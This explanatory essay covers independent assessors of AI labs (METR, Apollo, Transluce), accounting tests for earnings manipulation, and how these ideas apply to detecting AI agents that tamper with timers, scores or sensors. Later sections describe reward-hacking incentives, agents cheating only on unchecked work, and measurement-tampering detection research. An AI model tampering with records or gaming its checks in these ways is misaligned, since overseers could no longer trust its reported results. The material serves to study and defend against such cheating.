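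Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

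A METR report in November showed how much that power can matter. METR had spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

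METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers know what kind of gap there is. But they still have to take the conclusion largely on trust, which makes METR's independence more important. The redactions were also unusual. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

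Access did let METR compare Anthropic's public account with its private one. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases describe 1.97 accurately, so a reader without the private report could not have noticed the choice of words.

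OpenAI chose four assessors for its first round: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and timing publication, and OpenAI can ask for delays. The terms for one assessor are public in more detail, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

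| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve its staff |
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Payment | None for the November report; free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
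| What the assessor can disclose | Whether redactions affected its findings | Refused requests, and whether restrictions affected its findings |

Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is useful because managers can't keep a finding from the people who oversee them. But the public will learn nothing directly about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

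The other assessors have different terms. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can disclose a refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

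What an assessor is allowed to examine can determine the result before the assessment starts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it. By early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported concerns that the limits on access could prevent a definitive finding. A report that found no subversion under those limits would be weaker evidence of safety than its conclusion might suggest.

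An assessor that refuses payment still depends on the company for access. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, but the two have not settled the terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has there, and that many METR staff have social ties to AI company employees that would disqualify them under the rules for accountants. Anthropic announced its terms a month later, but they still depend on its consent. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has legal powers that the bank can't cancel.

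METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't hold back criticism. That spring, it had reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. This one case doesn't show how either organization would behave if a finding threatened a major product.

Under a reform like Gujarat's, an outside body would assign assessors, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat part of their work. That would be hard at present because only a few organizations can assess leading AI models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Gujarat's auditors also measured defined pollutants against legal limits, while AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that somebody could simply verify, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should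 be transparent*. Cotra argues for publishing the evidence so that outsiders can develop better standards. Until such standards exist, two honest assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and it would be difficult to identify a lenient one.

### A checklist for judging independence

1. **Who chose the checker?** Random assignment by an outsider is best. If the checked party chose, find out whether it could have picked someone more lenient, and whether it can replace the checker next year.
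2. **What does the checker stand to lose by reporting bad news?** Include future access, other contracts and a possible job or takeover as well as the fee.
3. **Does the budget cover the work?** If a check costs less than the measurements it requires, someone has probably skipped them.
4. **Who decides what the checker sees, and when?** Ask for a list of refused requests, and whether any visits or tests were unannounced.
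5. **Who can cut or delay the report?** Ask whether the conclusions depend on anything removed, and whether someone above the checked party receives the full version.
6. **Does anyone repeat a random sample of the checks?** The people who repeat them should not depend on the checker or on the checked party.
7. **Would the checker make the same mistakes as the agent?** For an AI grader, compare its scores with those of another model family and plant some known cheating.
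8. **Has the checker ever reported something the checked party disliked?** If so, find out whether it kept its job and its access.

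## Looking for signs of manipulation in the record itself

An independent checker may have little except the reported numbers, which are usually all that investors have. Either can estimate what an honest record would probably look like and see how far the reported one departs from it. Accounting researchers have built several tests on this idea and measured how often some of them go wrong.

### The Jones model

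In 1991 the accounting researcher Jennifer Jones proposed a way to estimate a firm's normal accruals. A growing firm usually has more unpaid invoices, which raise its accruals. A firm with many buildings and machines records more depreciation, which lowers them. The *Jones model* predicts accruals from these two influences:

TA / A = α₁ × (1 / A) + α₂ × (ΔREV / A) + α₃ × (PPE / A) + ε

TA is total accruals, ΔREV is the change in revenue since last year, and PPE is fixed assets (property, plant and equipment). Dividing by A, last year's total assets, makes large and small firms comparable. Researchers estimate the coefficients α₁, α₂ and α₃ from the firm's own earlier years or from other firms in the same industry and year. The remainder, ε, is the firm's *abnormal accruals*, also called discretionary accruals.

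The model works less well when managers inflate sales. A manager who books next year's credit sales early raises both accruals and revenue. The extra revenue raises the model's predicted accruals, which hides part of the manipulation. The *modified Jones model* therefore subtracts growth in receivables, the money customers owe, from revenue growth. This adjustment counts all growth in unpaid sales as suspect, including growth from honest sales on credit. Cohen and colleagues estimate the model's coefficients without the adjustment and apply it only when they calculate a firm's expected accruals.

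Take an invented firm that had assets of $1,000 million last year. Its revenue has risen by $100 million and its receivables by $40 million. It has fixed assets of $500 million and accruals of $30 million. Suppose the coefficients are 5, 0.10 and −0.06. As a share of last year's assets, the calculation is:

| | Jones | Modified Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Size term: 5 / 1,000 | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Revenue: 0.10 × 100 / 1,000, or 0.10 × 60 / 1,000 | +1.0% | +0.6% |
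| Fixed assets: −0.06 × 500 / 1,000 | −3.0% | −3.0% |
| Expected accruals | −1.5% | −1.9% |
| Actual accruals: 30 / 1,000 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Abnormal accruals | 4.5% | 4.9% |

### Why one firm proves little

Honest firms also depart from the prediction, so abnormal accruals of $45 million may look suspicious but do not prove manipulation. Suppose honest firms' abnormal accruals follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 9 percent of assets. About 31 percent of honest firms would then have abnormal accruals at least as high as this firm's 4.5 percent.

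Averaging over many firms cancels out much of the noise. Let δ be the average manipulation and σ the standard deviation. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the manipulation with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, a researcher needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

firms. With σ = 9 percent and δ = 4.5 percent, that comes to 32. The result would show that the group had inflated its earnings on average, but not which of the 32 firms had done it.

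Real cases can be much smaller. *Earnings Management* describes how Bausch & Lomb's contact lens division shipped large quantities of lenses to distributors less than two weeks before the end of 1993. Staff had given some distributors unauthorized rights to return the lenses, so the company should not have counted them as sold. According to the SEC, this overstated the year's profit by at least $17.6 million, or 11 percent. That was only about 0.7 percent of the company's assets. At the same σ, detecting manipulation of that size would take more than 1,200 similar firms.

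A standard deviation of 9 percent is also optimistic. Cohen and colleagues found 20 percent in their full sample and 11 percent in a subsample of larger firms. At 20 percent, the invented example would require about 155 firms instead of 32.

### Tests of the accrual models

In 1995 Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney added known amounts of manipulation to real firms' accounts and counted how often the models detected it. The models detected manipulation worth 5 percent of assets less than 30 percent of the time. *Earnings Management* repeats the exercise with 1,000 firms and finds that the models generally detect well under half of manipulations smaller than 10 percent of assets.

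The same exercise measured false alarms. A test at the 5 percent significance level should wrongly find inflated earnings in about 5 percent of unmanipulated firm-years, but the two Jones models did so in about 8 percent. One possible reason is that the calculation left out some of the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients.

*Detecting Earnings Management*, which draws on 19,424 firm-years in the United Kingdom, reports better results than the 1995 tests. The modified Jones model detected manipulation equal to 2 percent of assets 48 percent of the time and manipulation equal to 5 percent nearly always. But the study tested 500 firm-years at once, whereas the 1995 tests judged each firm separately. Much of the improvement comes from the larger group, so it is little help to someone judging a single company.

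Unusually good or bad performance can also cause false alarms, because it affects accruals even when nobody manipulates them. *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures* recommends comparing each firm with another that performs similarly. This helps if the two firms' accruals respond to performance in the same way. However, a manipulated profit can lead the researcher to choose the wrong match.

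Ray Ball's objection that the estimated amounts are implausibly large applies to these models. In Cohen and colleagues' data, the absolute value of abnormal accruals averaged 11 percent of assets. As a check, they generated random numbers with the same standard deviation, and the absolute value of those averaged 17 percent. The 11 percent figure does not show that the typical firm manipulated its profit by that much, because abnormal accruals are whatever the models leave unexplained, and manipulation is only one possible cause.

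Large abnormal accruals are still some evidence of manipulation. In Cohen and colleagues' sample, all but one of the firms involved in accounting scandals were in the top tenth by size of abnormal accruals in 2000 and 2001. But that tenth also included hundreds of firms that nobody had accused.

Some frauds barely affect accruals, the difference between profit and operating cash flow. When WorldCom recorded running costs as asset purchases, the payments counted as investment, so its reported profit and operating cash flow both rose. Accruals would have changed very little, and the Jones model would probably have missed the scheme.

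Researchers are still trying to improve the predictions. *Accounting for uncertainty* (2021) describes the modified Jones model as the usual choice and proposes averaging the results of several models. Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026), in *Estimating discretionary accruals*, estimate a firm's true profitability from its earnings, cash flow and prior information, and then derive its normal accruals. Making the predictions accurate enough to halve σ would cut the number of firms needed by three-quarters.

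### Models of real earnings management

Roychowdhury applied the same approach to business activity. Let S be this year's sales, S₋₁ last year's, and ΔS and ΔS₋₁ the changes in sales this year and last year. As Cohen and colleagues write the models, a firm's normal levels are:

- Operating cash flow / A = k₁ / A + k₂ × S / A + k₃ × ΔS / A
- Production costs / A = k₁ / A + k₂ × S / A + k₃ × ΔS / A + k₄ × ΔS₋₁ / A
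- Discretionary spending / A = k₁ / A + k₂ × S₋₁ / A

Each equation has its own coefficients. Unusually low cash flow for a given level of sales may mean that the firm has offered discounts or easy credit. High production costs may mean overproduction, and low discretionary spending may mean cuts to research or advertising. The last equation uses the previous year's sales because otherwise a firm that pushed up this year's sales would seem to have cut its spending even if it had not.

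Production costs are the cost of goods sold plus the growth in unsold stock. If the overproducing factory with fixed costs of $1 million also pays $4 per unit for materials and labor, making 200,000 units instead of 100,000 raises its production costs from $1.4 million to $1.8 million with no change in sales. Delaying a write-off of old stock leaves production costs unchanged, because it lowers the cost of goods sold and raises the value of the stock by the same amount. Production costs can therefore distinguish overproduction from at least one accounting trick.

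*Detecting Earnings Management* tested these models on 500 randomly chosen firm-years. A 5 percent test should give a positive result about 5 percent of the time when nobody has added any manipulation:

| Model | Positive results with nothing added | Positive results with manipulation added |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | At least 80% | 71% at 10% of assets |
| Discretionary spending | 53% | 8% at 3–4% of assets, 95% at 10% |
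| Production costs | 64% | Nearly 100% from 3% of assets |

The production model looks powerful only because it gives a positive result most of the time, with or without manipulation. The spending model's positive results first became rarer, then more common, so something other than the added manipulation was evidently affecting them. In a second sample, in which the same firm could appear in several years and the manipulation reversed, the errors were mostly smaller, and the production model's error changed direction. The very high false alarm rates may therefore be partly due to how the researchers drew the first sample.

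Anup Srivastava argued in 2019 that the models also mistake differences in competitive strategy for manipulation. A discount retailer, for example, may spend little on advertising every year because low prices attract its customers. Comparing a firm with its own past helps. When the UK study added the previous year's spending to the spending model, the false signal disappeared, and the model detected spending cuts equal to 1 percent of assets 80 percent of the time. But a firm that has underspent for years will look normal by this standard.

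The study also warns that unequal detection can bias research on displacement. If one model detects small manipulations and another misses them, a measured switch between accruals and real activities may partly result from the difference in detection.

### The Beneish score

In 1999 Messod Beneish combined eight measures into one score, often called the *M-score*, which estimates how closely a firm resembles known manipulators:

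M = −4.84 + 0.920 × receivables + 0.528 × margin + 0.404 × asset quality + 0.892 × sales growth + 0.115 × depreciation − 0.172 × overheads − 0.327 × debt + 4.679 × accruals / assets

The first seven measures are indexes that compare this year with last year and equal 1 if nothing has changed. The receivables index, for example, rises when customers owe more relative to sales. A firm with no changes and no accruals scores −2.48, and under a common rule, any score above −1.78 is suspicious.

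An honest firm can easily cross that threshold. Suppose a young company increases its sales by 40 percent, partly by giving customers longer to pay, so that receivables rise by half relative to sales. Its accruals are 3 percent of assets. The sales growth, receivables and accruals add 0.36, 0.46 and 0.14 respectively, bringing the score to −1.52. An investor cannot tell from the score whether the company's customers exist.

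With a slightly lower cutoff, the model caught 76 percent of the manipulators in Beneish's data and wrongly flagged 17.5 percent of the other firms. According to Beneish, the model could identify about half of manipulators before the public learned of the manipulation, and that figure is a better guide to its practical use.

Such figures depend on which manipulators get caught. Dechow et al. (2011) note that the SEC may be more likely to pursue cases where the share price fell rapidly after the manipulation came to light, because investors' losses are then easier to identify. A score based on known cases may therefore miss quieter forms of manipulation. Undetected manipulators also count as honest firms in the data, so some apparent false alarms may be firms that did manipulate their accounts. Dechow et al. add that samples based on lawsuits or corrected accounts have similar problems.

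### First-digit tests

In many sets of naturally occurring numbers that range from very small to very large, more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit. *Benford's law* gives the expected share that begin with digit d as

log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, which many datasets roughly follow, 30.1 percent of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6 percent begin with 9. People who invent numbers often spread the first digits more evenly, so auditors sometimes compare a ledger with these shares.

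The test detects only widespread changes. In a ledger of 1,000 entries, about 301 should begin with 1, but chance alone can easily move that count by 28 in either direction. A manager who adds ten huge false entries will therefore almost certainly escape detection. A company's published statements contain too few numbers for the test to be very informative. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) collected statements from 43 large US companies, with an average of 37 current-year figures per company. About 11 of 37 figures should begin with 1, and anything from 6 to 16 would be unremarkable.

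Multiplying every sale by 1.05 would leave the overall pattern of digits almost unchanged. But an honest business that sells mainly $9.99 subscriptions would have far more nines than expected.

In 1988 Charles Carslaw reported that the profits of New Zealand companies had more zeros and fewer nines than expected as their second digit. A manager with a profit of $1.98 million may want to report $2.0 million. The pattern is evidence that some firms round up, but an outsider cannot tell which of the firms reporting $2.0 million did so.

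### The gap in reported earnings just below zero

If many managers turn small losses into small profits, few firms will report small losses and unusually many will report small profits. David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev found this pattern among US firms in 1997. They estimated that 30 to 44 percent of firms that would otherwise have reported a small loss managed their earnings to show a profit.

The test assumes that the number of firms should change smoothly from one range of earnings to the next. Suppose 120 firms lose between 1 and 2 percent of their value, 80 lose less than 1 percent, and 240 earn less than 1 percent. The middle group should contain about (120 + 240) / 2 = 180 firms, but it has 100 fewer. In a large sample, the standard deviation of that difference is about √(80 + 360/4) = 13, so chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of 100.

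Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 that the gap can arise without manipulation, from the way researchers scale earnings. Suppose one firm earns 5 cents a share and another loses 5 cents, and investors pay $10 for the profitable firm's shares but only $2 for the other's. Divided by price, the profit is 0.5 percent and the loss is 2.5 percent, so the loss is now further from zero than the profit, though the two were the same size. Durtschi and Easton found no such gap in earnings per share before this division. They also showed that the choice of sample affects the pattern.

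A gap that remains after these corrections could still come from real achievement, if managers close to a loss work harder to win customers. Gerakos and colleagues note that no strong evidence links the gap to discretionary accruals. *Detecting Earnings Management*, however, finds signs of accrual manipulation and some forms of real manipulation among firms that just beat a benchmark. The gap seems useful for choosing which firms to examine, but it is weak evidence against any one of them.

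### How manipulation reverses

Time can help to separate the two kinds of manipulation. Gerakos and colleagues give the example of a firm that normally has sales of $100, expenses of $60 and a profit of $40. In one year its sales drop to $90. Its managers can hide the drop by understating bad debts by $10 or by spending $10 less on advertising:

| | Profit in the bad year | Profit the next year | Total over five years |
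|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | $30 | $40 | $190 |
| Bad debts understated | $40 | $30 | $190 |
| Advertising cut | $40 | $25 | $185 |

The unpaid debts later become a $10 expense, which lowers accruals. Cutting advertising loses the firm $15 of cash sales, more than the $10 it saved. In the model, the later loss is (1 + γR) × R, where R is the spending cut and γ is the severity of the damage. With R = 10 and γ = 0.05, the loss is 1.5 × 10 = $15.

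Because of this difference, Gerakos and colleagues could find signs of both kinds of manipulation in their annual test but only accrual manipulation in their quarterly one. In the annual test, for each dollar of profit, the next year's change in profit was 13.8 cents worse at the suspicious firms than at the others. About 7.9 cents of this came through cash and 5.8 cents through accruals. In the quarterly test, the gap was 8.9 cents, with no clear difference in cash.

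The method is more specific than looking at a single year's abnormal accruals because it predicts where the later damage should appear. For example, cutting advertising should reduce later sales, but in the annual test the difference in later sales was too small to distinguish from chance. The suspicious firms in that test also had rising profits without growing sales, which may have come from a temporary saving. In that case, their profits would fall back even if the firms were honest.

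*Detecting Earnings Management*, a 2012 study by Patricia Dechow and colleagues, found that allowing for the reversal of false accruals raised the power of accrual tests by around 40 percent. The method assumes that false accruals reverse fully in the next period. It loses power if the reversal comes later, and an investor who waits for the reversal may already have lost money.

### Signs in an AI agent's record

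An AI agent's record can show similar patterns. Suppose agents have to make a program at least twice as fast, and many runs report a speedup between 2.00 and 2.05 but very few report one between 1.95 and 2.00. The agents may have altered the timer, or they may have worked honestly, measured their progress and stopped when they reached the target.

A developer can test for manipulation by experiment. They can set the target at 2 in some runs and 2.5 in others, chosen at random. If the cluster of scores moves with the target, the agents are responding to the target. They can then block access to the timer in a random half of the runs. If the cluster shrinks in those runs, some of the agents had probably been altering the record.

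Implausible speed can be stronger evidence because it may conflict with a physical limit. A program that has to read a 40-gigabyte file from a disk that delivers 2 gigabytes a second needs at least 20 seconds. If the record shows 3 seconds, the program may have skipped most of the file, or someone may have changed the timer. An innocent explanation is that the computer kept the file in memory after an earlier run. A result that is much faster than usual but physically possible is weaker evidence, because the agent's task may have been to find an unusually fast method.

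Comparing a result with the work logged is the closest equivalent to comparing profit with cash. If an agent reports that it tested a model on 10,000 examples but the log shows only 200, the result needs an explanation. The same is true if the score file changed after the last test finished. These signs are useful only if the agent could not also write the log.

A developer could build a version of the Jones model by using honest runs to predict the score from the difficulty of the task, the time spent and the number of tests run, and then looking for scores well above the prediction. The developer can lock the scorer to create runs that are known to be honest, and can repeat a task far more easily than a researcher can find another firm. But an excellent idea would also produce a score well above the prediction, just as tampering would. Digit tests would work less well here, because there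 is no reason to expect scores between 0 and 100 to follow Benford's law.

Language models can also check records, but they may raise too many false alarms. Panda gave models financial statements and asked whether the numbers were consistent. The main test contained 43 clean statements and 62 with an error that Panda had inserted. In nine of fourteen complete runs, the model wrongly flagged 95 to 100 percent of the clean statements. One likely cause is that the statements left out some items. For example, a firm's retained earnings may rise by less than its profit because it paid dividends, and a model that does not see the dividends may report an error.

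One model flagged none of the clean statements and found every inserted error. When Panda rounded the numbers as companies normally do, the model still raised no false alarms but found only 79 percent of the errors. With zero false alarms in 43 statements, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. More importantly, a consistency check cannot detect a false estimate if the manipulator carries it through all the accounts. A firm that enters $2,000 for bad debts instead of $10,000 can still have books that balance.

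### Why most flagged runs may be honest

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose an agent tampers in 10 of 1,000 runs. A detector catches 90 percent of the tampered runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Honest | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

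Only 9 of the 58.5 flagged runs, or about 15 percent, are tampered. In general, if π is the share of runs that are tampered, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false alarm rate, the share of flagged runs that are tampered is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The share of flagged runs that involve cheating depends heavily on the agent. Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If this detector worked equally well on both, about 13 percent of flagged runs would involve cheating for the first model and about 97 percent for the second. A developer who switched to an agent that cheats less would therefore find that a larger share of alarms were false, even though the detector had not become worse.

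The Beneish score has the same limitation. If 1 percent of firms manipulate their accounts and the score flags 76 percent of them and 17.5 percent of the rest, only about 4 percent of the flagged firms are manipulators.

Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching the last few tampered runs. If the detector in the table caught all ten tampered runs, the share of flagged runs that were tampered would rise only from 15 to 17 percent. If its false-alarm rate fell from 5 to 1 percent instead, the share would rise to 48 percent. Adding a second test with the original error rates would raise the share to about 77 percent among runs flagged by both, provided the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Two tests that both react to unusually high scores would make related mistakes.

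A detector with many false alarms can still save work. A developer who inspected the 58 or 59 flagged runs would expect to find nine of the ten tampered ones without reading the other 941. But if the developer punished the agent for every flagged run without inspecting it, about five in six punishments would be for honest work.

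## Checking the record against evidence the agent does not control

A firm that records $500,000 of stock it never bought can still have books that balance, so tests that use only the firm's own numbers can miss the false entry. An auditor who visits the warehouse and finds empty shelves can detect it. The empty shelves are *outside evidence*, which is evidence about the achievement that the agent neither produces nor controls.

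### How auditors get outside evidence

| Procedure | What the auditor does | How a manager might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting stock | Looks on the shelves for items in the books, and in the books for items on the shelves | Moves the same goods from one warehouse to the next |
| Confirmation | Asks banks and customers directly what they hold or owe | Gives a false address, or recruits the person who replies |
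| Recalculation | Redoes sums such as interest or depreciation | Falsifies the figures that go into the sum |
| Testing journal entries | Picks unusual entries and asks for the documents behind them | Forges the documents |

Auditors check stock in both directions because each direction finds a different error. Checking the books against the shelves finds recorded goods that don't exist, and checking the shelves against the books finds goods that were never recorded. Recalculation is the weakest of the four because it uses the firm's own inputs. If a firm invents $100,000 of sales and records a bad-debt charge of 10 percent, recalculation will confirm the $10,000 charge without revealing that the sales are fake.

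Auditors look especially at journal entries with round amounts, entries made after the books should have closed, and entries by senior people who rarely make any. They also look for entries without a proper explanation, such as WorldCom's $239 million entry, which had only a sticky note behind it.

These checks work better without warning. Managers at Phar-Mor, a US drugstore chain that collapsed in 1992, knew in advance which few stores the auditors would visit. They kept those stores' stock records accurate and added the false stock to the records of other stores.

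### McKesson & Robbins and Wirecard

Until the late 1930s, American auditors didn't have to count stock or write to customers to confirm what they owed. This made it easier for McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, to report assets it didn't have. Its president, known as F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. The company's 1937 accounts listed about $87 million in assets, of which about $19 million did not exist. Roughly half of the missing amount was drugs supposedly stored in Canada, and most of the rest was money that customers supposedly owed.

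The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had checked the paperwork, which Musica and his brothers had forged. The company's treasurer became suspicious, and the fraud came to light in December 1938. The next year, the professional body for American accountants made stock counts and letters to customers a normal part of an audit.

Confirmation letters alone might not have exposed Musica, because they are only as reliable as the person who answers them, and one of his brothers ran the trading firm that supposedly sold the drugs.

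Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in June 2020 after it could not find €1.9 billion it had reported as cash. The money was supposedly in bank accounts managed by a trustee. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years the auditor, EY, had not asked the Singapore bank where the money was supposedly held to confirm the balances directly. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. By 2020, the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. Both said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents for its supposed accounts there were false, and EY refused to approve Wirecard's financial statements. Wirecard then said the money probably did not exist.

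EY's file therefore contained documents that looked like outside evidence but had come through the people EY was checking. International standards already required auditors to keep control of confirmation requests, so a stricter rule might not have helped.

The US standard on confirmations, AS 2310, requires auditors to confirm cash held by outside parties, or to get the same information by directly accessing the outside party's records. Auditors must choose what to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies themselves. The standard applies to audits of financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The revised international standard on fraud, ISA 240, covers tests of journal entries and calls for auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable. It applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

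### How frauds come to light

Tips expose more frauds than audits do. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) studied 1,921 cases for its 2024 *Report to the Nations*. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, internal audits 14 percent and external audits 3 percent. More than half of the tips came from employees.

These figures don't show that external audits are nearly useless, because most of the cases were thefts by employees, often too small to matter to an auditor of the whole company's accounts. Only about 5 percent involved false financial statements. The ACFE also can't count frauds that audits prevented or that nobody found.

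Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that last group in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023). When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look for old problems. Suppose old frauds then came to light at 6 percent of those clients, but at only 2 percent of similar companies. If the two groups had been equally dishonest, the usual scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds. The estimate from the real data was also about a third. Dyck and colleagues concluded that about 10 percent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a likely range of 7 to 14 percent.

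The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were, the usual detection rate is higher than a third. But the new auditors probably missed some frauds too, which would make the rate lower.

### How many entries to check

An auditor can rarely check everything. If a share f of entries is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

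1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the ledger's entries are false, an auditor who checks 59 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. If 1 percent are false, the auditor needs to check 299 for the same chance. The size of the ledger hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The formula holds only if the auditor recognizes every false entry they check. If forged documents fool the auditor 30 percent of the time, only 3.5 percent of entries are recognizably false, and the auditor needs 85 checks instead of 59.

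Checking entries at random is a poor way to find a few large false ones. If 10 entries in a ledger of 100,000 are false, 59 checks have about a 0.6 percent chance of finding one. Auditors can instead pick dollars at random and check the entries that contain them. If the 10 false entries make up 5 percent of the money, 59 random dollars give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Someone checking an AI agent's work could similarly pick runs at random, with each run's chance of being picked proportional to how much it adds to the final score.

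### When the chance of a check deters

A check deters an agent that weighs consequences if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

p × L > g.

Here p is the chance of getting caught, L is everything the agent loses if caught, and g is what it gains by altering the record. If the executive's false entry adds $800 to a bonus and has a 20 percent chance of being discovered, L must exceed $4,000. A clawback takes back only the $800, so fines, a lost job or prosecution must add more than $3,200 to the loss.

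Developers should compare the expected reward from cheating with the expected reward from honest work. Suppose an AI system in training gets a reward of 1 for passing and can always pass by cheating. The developer checks a random 10 percent of attempts against outside evidence, and a caught cheat scores −F. Cheating then earns 0.9 − 0.1F on average. If honest attempts pass 80 percent of the time, cheating earns less than honest work when F is above 1. If they pass only 20 percent of the time, F must be above 7.

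Both calculations fail if the agent can tell which work someone will check, because it can then be honest in that work and cheat in the rest, as Phar-Mor's managers did.

### Several sensors and a set of trusted examples

An AI agent may be able to tamper with every sensor its supervisor would use, leaving no independent reading to check the record against. Roger and colleagues looked for evidence inside a model instead. To predict that all three checks on the vault will pass after the diamond is gone, a model may have to keep track of both the diamond and the altered checks. A supervisor who could read that information would not have to trust the sensors.

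Their examples come in two sets. The *trusted* examples are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements match the truth. The *untrusted* examples are harder, and even when every measurement is positive, the success may be fake. A detector has to distinguish real successes from fake ones without any labeled fakes in its training data.

The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one. Researchers call this the *AUROC*. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Roger and colleagues built four datasets:

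| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Shine, hardness and printed contents | 0.93 |
| Stories | Will the AI in the story really reach its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transactions | Better than simple methods, far from perfect |
| Text | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features that an edited version should then have | Better than simple methods |
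| Programs | Is this program correct? | Results of 5 to 10 tests | No better than simple methods |

The stories resemble the Wirecard case. In one, the AI forges the bank's website and a network of transactions to deceive an auditor. But the language model GPT-4 generated both the stories and the answers about what the auditor would find and what was true, so this dataset measures how well detectors agree with GPT-4.

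The method that scored 0.93 relies on failed tampering:

1. Train a model to predict the measurements.
2. Collect the untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree, as when the vault passes the shine check but fails the hardness check.
3. Train a probe on the model's internal activity to tell these examples from the trusted ones.
4. Use the probe on examples in which every measurement is positive.

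The hope is that successful tampering looks much like clumsy tampering inside the model. This is a reason to have several sensors even if an agent can reach them all, because an agent that fakes only some of them leaves their readings in conflict. A second probe separated trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes look stranger, and scored 0.91 on the diamond programs.

Roger and colleagues also trained a probe on the true answers as an upper bound. Their text and summary table are inconsistent about whether the best methods came close to it on the diamond programs. The failure on the fourth dataset is more worrying, because judging whether code is correct is the most realistic of the four tasks. The methods may have failed there because the model predicted individual test results only moderately well (AUROC 0.77), and so may have been unable to identify which programs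 were wrong. That dataset also contains no strong traces of failed tampering for a probe to learn from.

The researchers wrote or generated all the tampering themselves, and no agent was trying to escape detection. Wong and colleagues found that training against a probe made it less reliable, which suggests that these scores would fall if developers used them as a reward.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

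Measurement tampering is a special case of a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates with cameras. Suppose a model predicts what cameras will show after various actions, and a planner picks the actions with the best-looking predictions. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras. The model in some sense has the information that tampering occurred, since it predicted the false picture, but nobody has a reliable way to make it report that information. Finding a way is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

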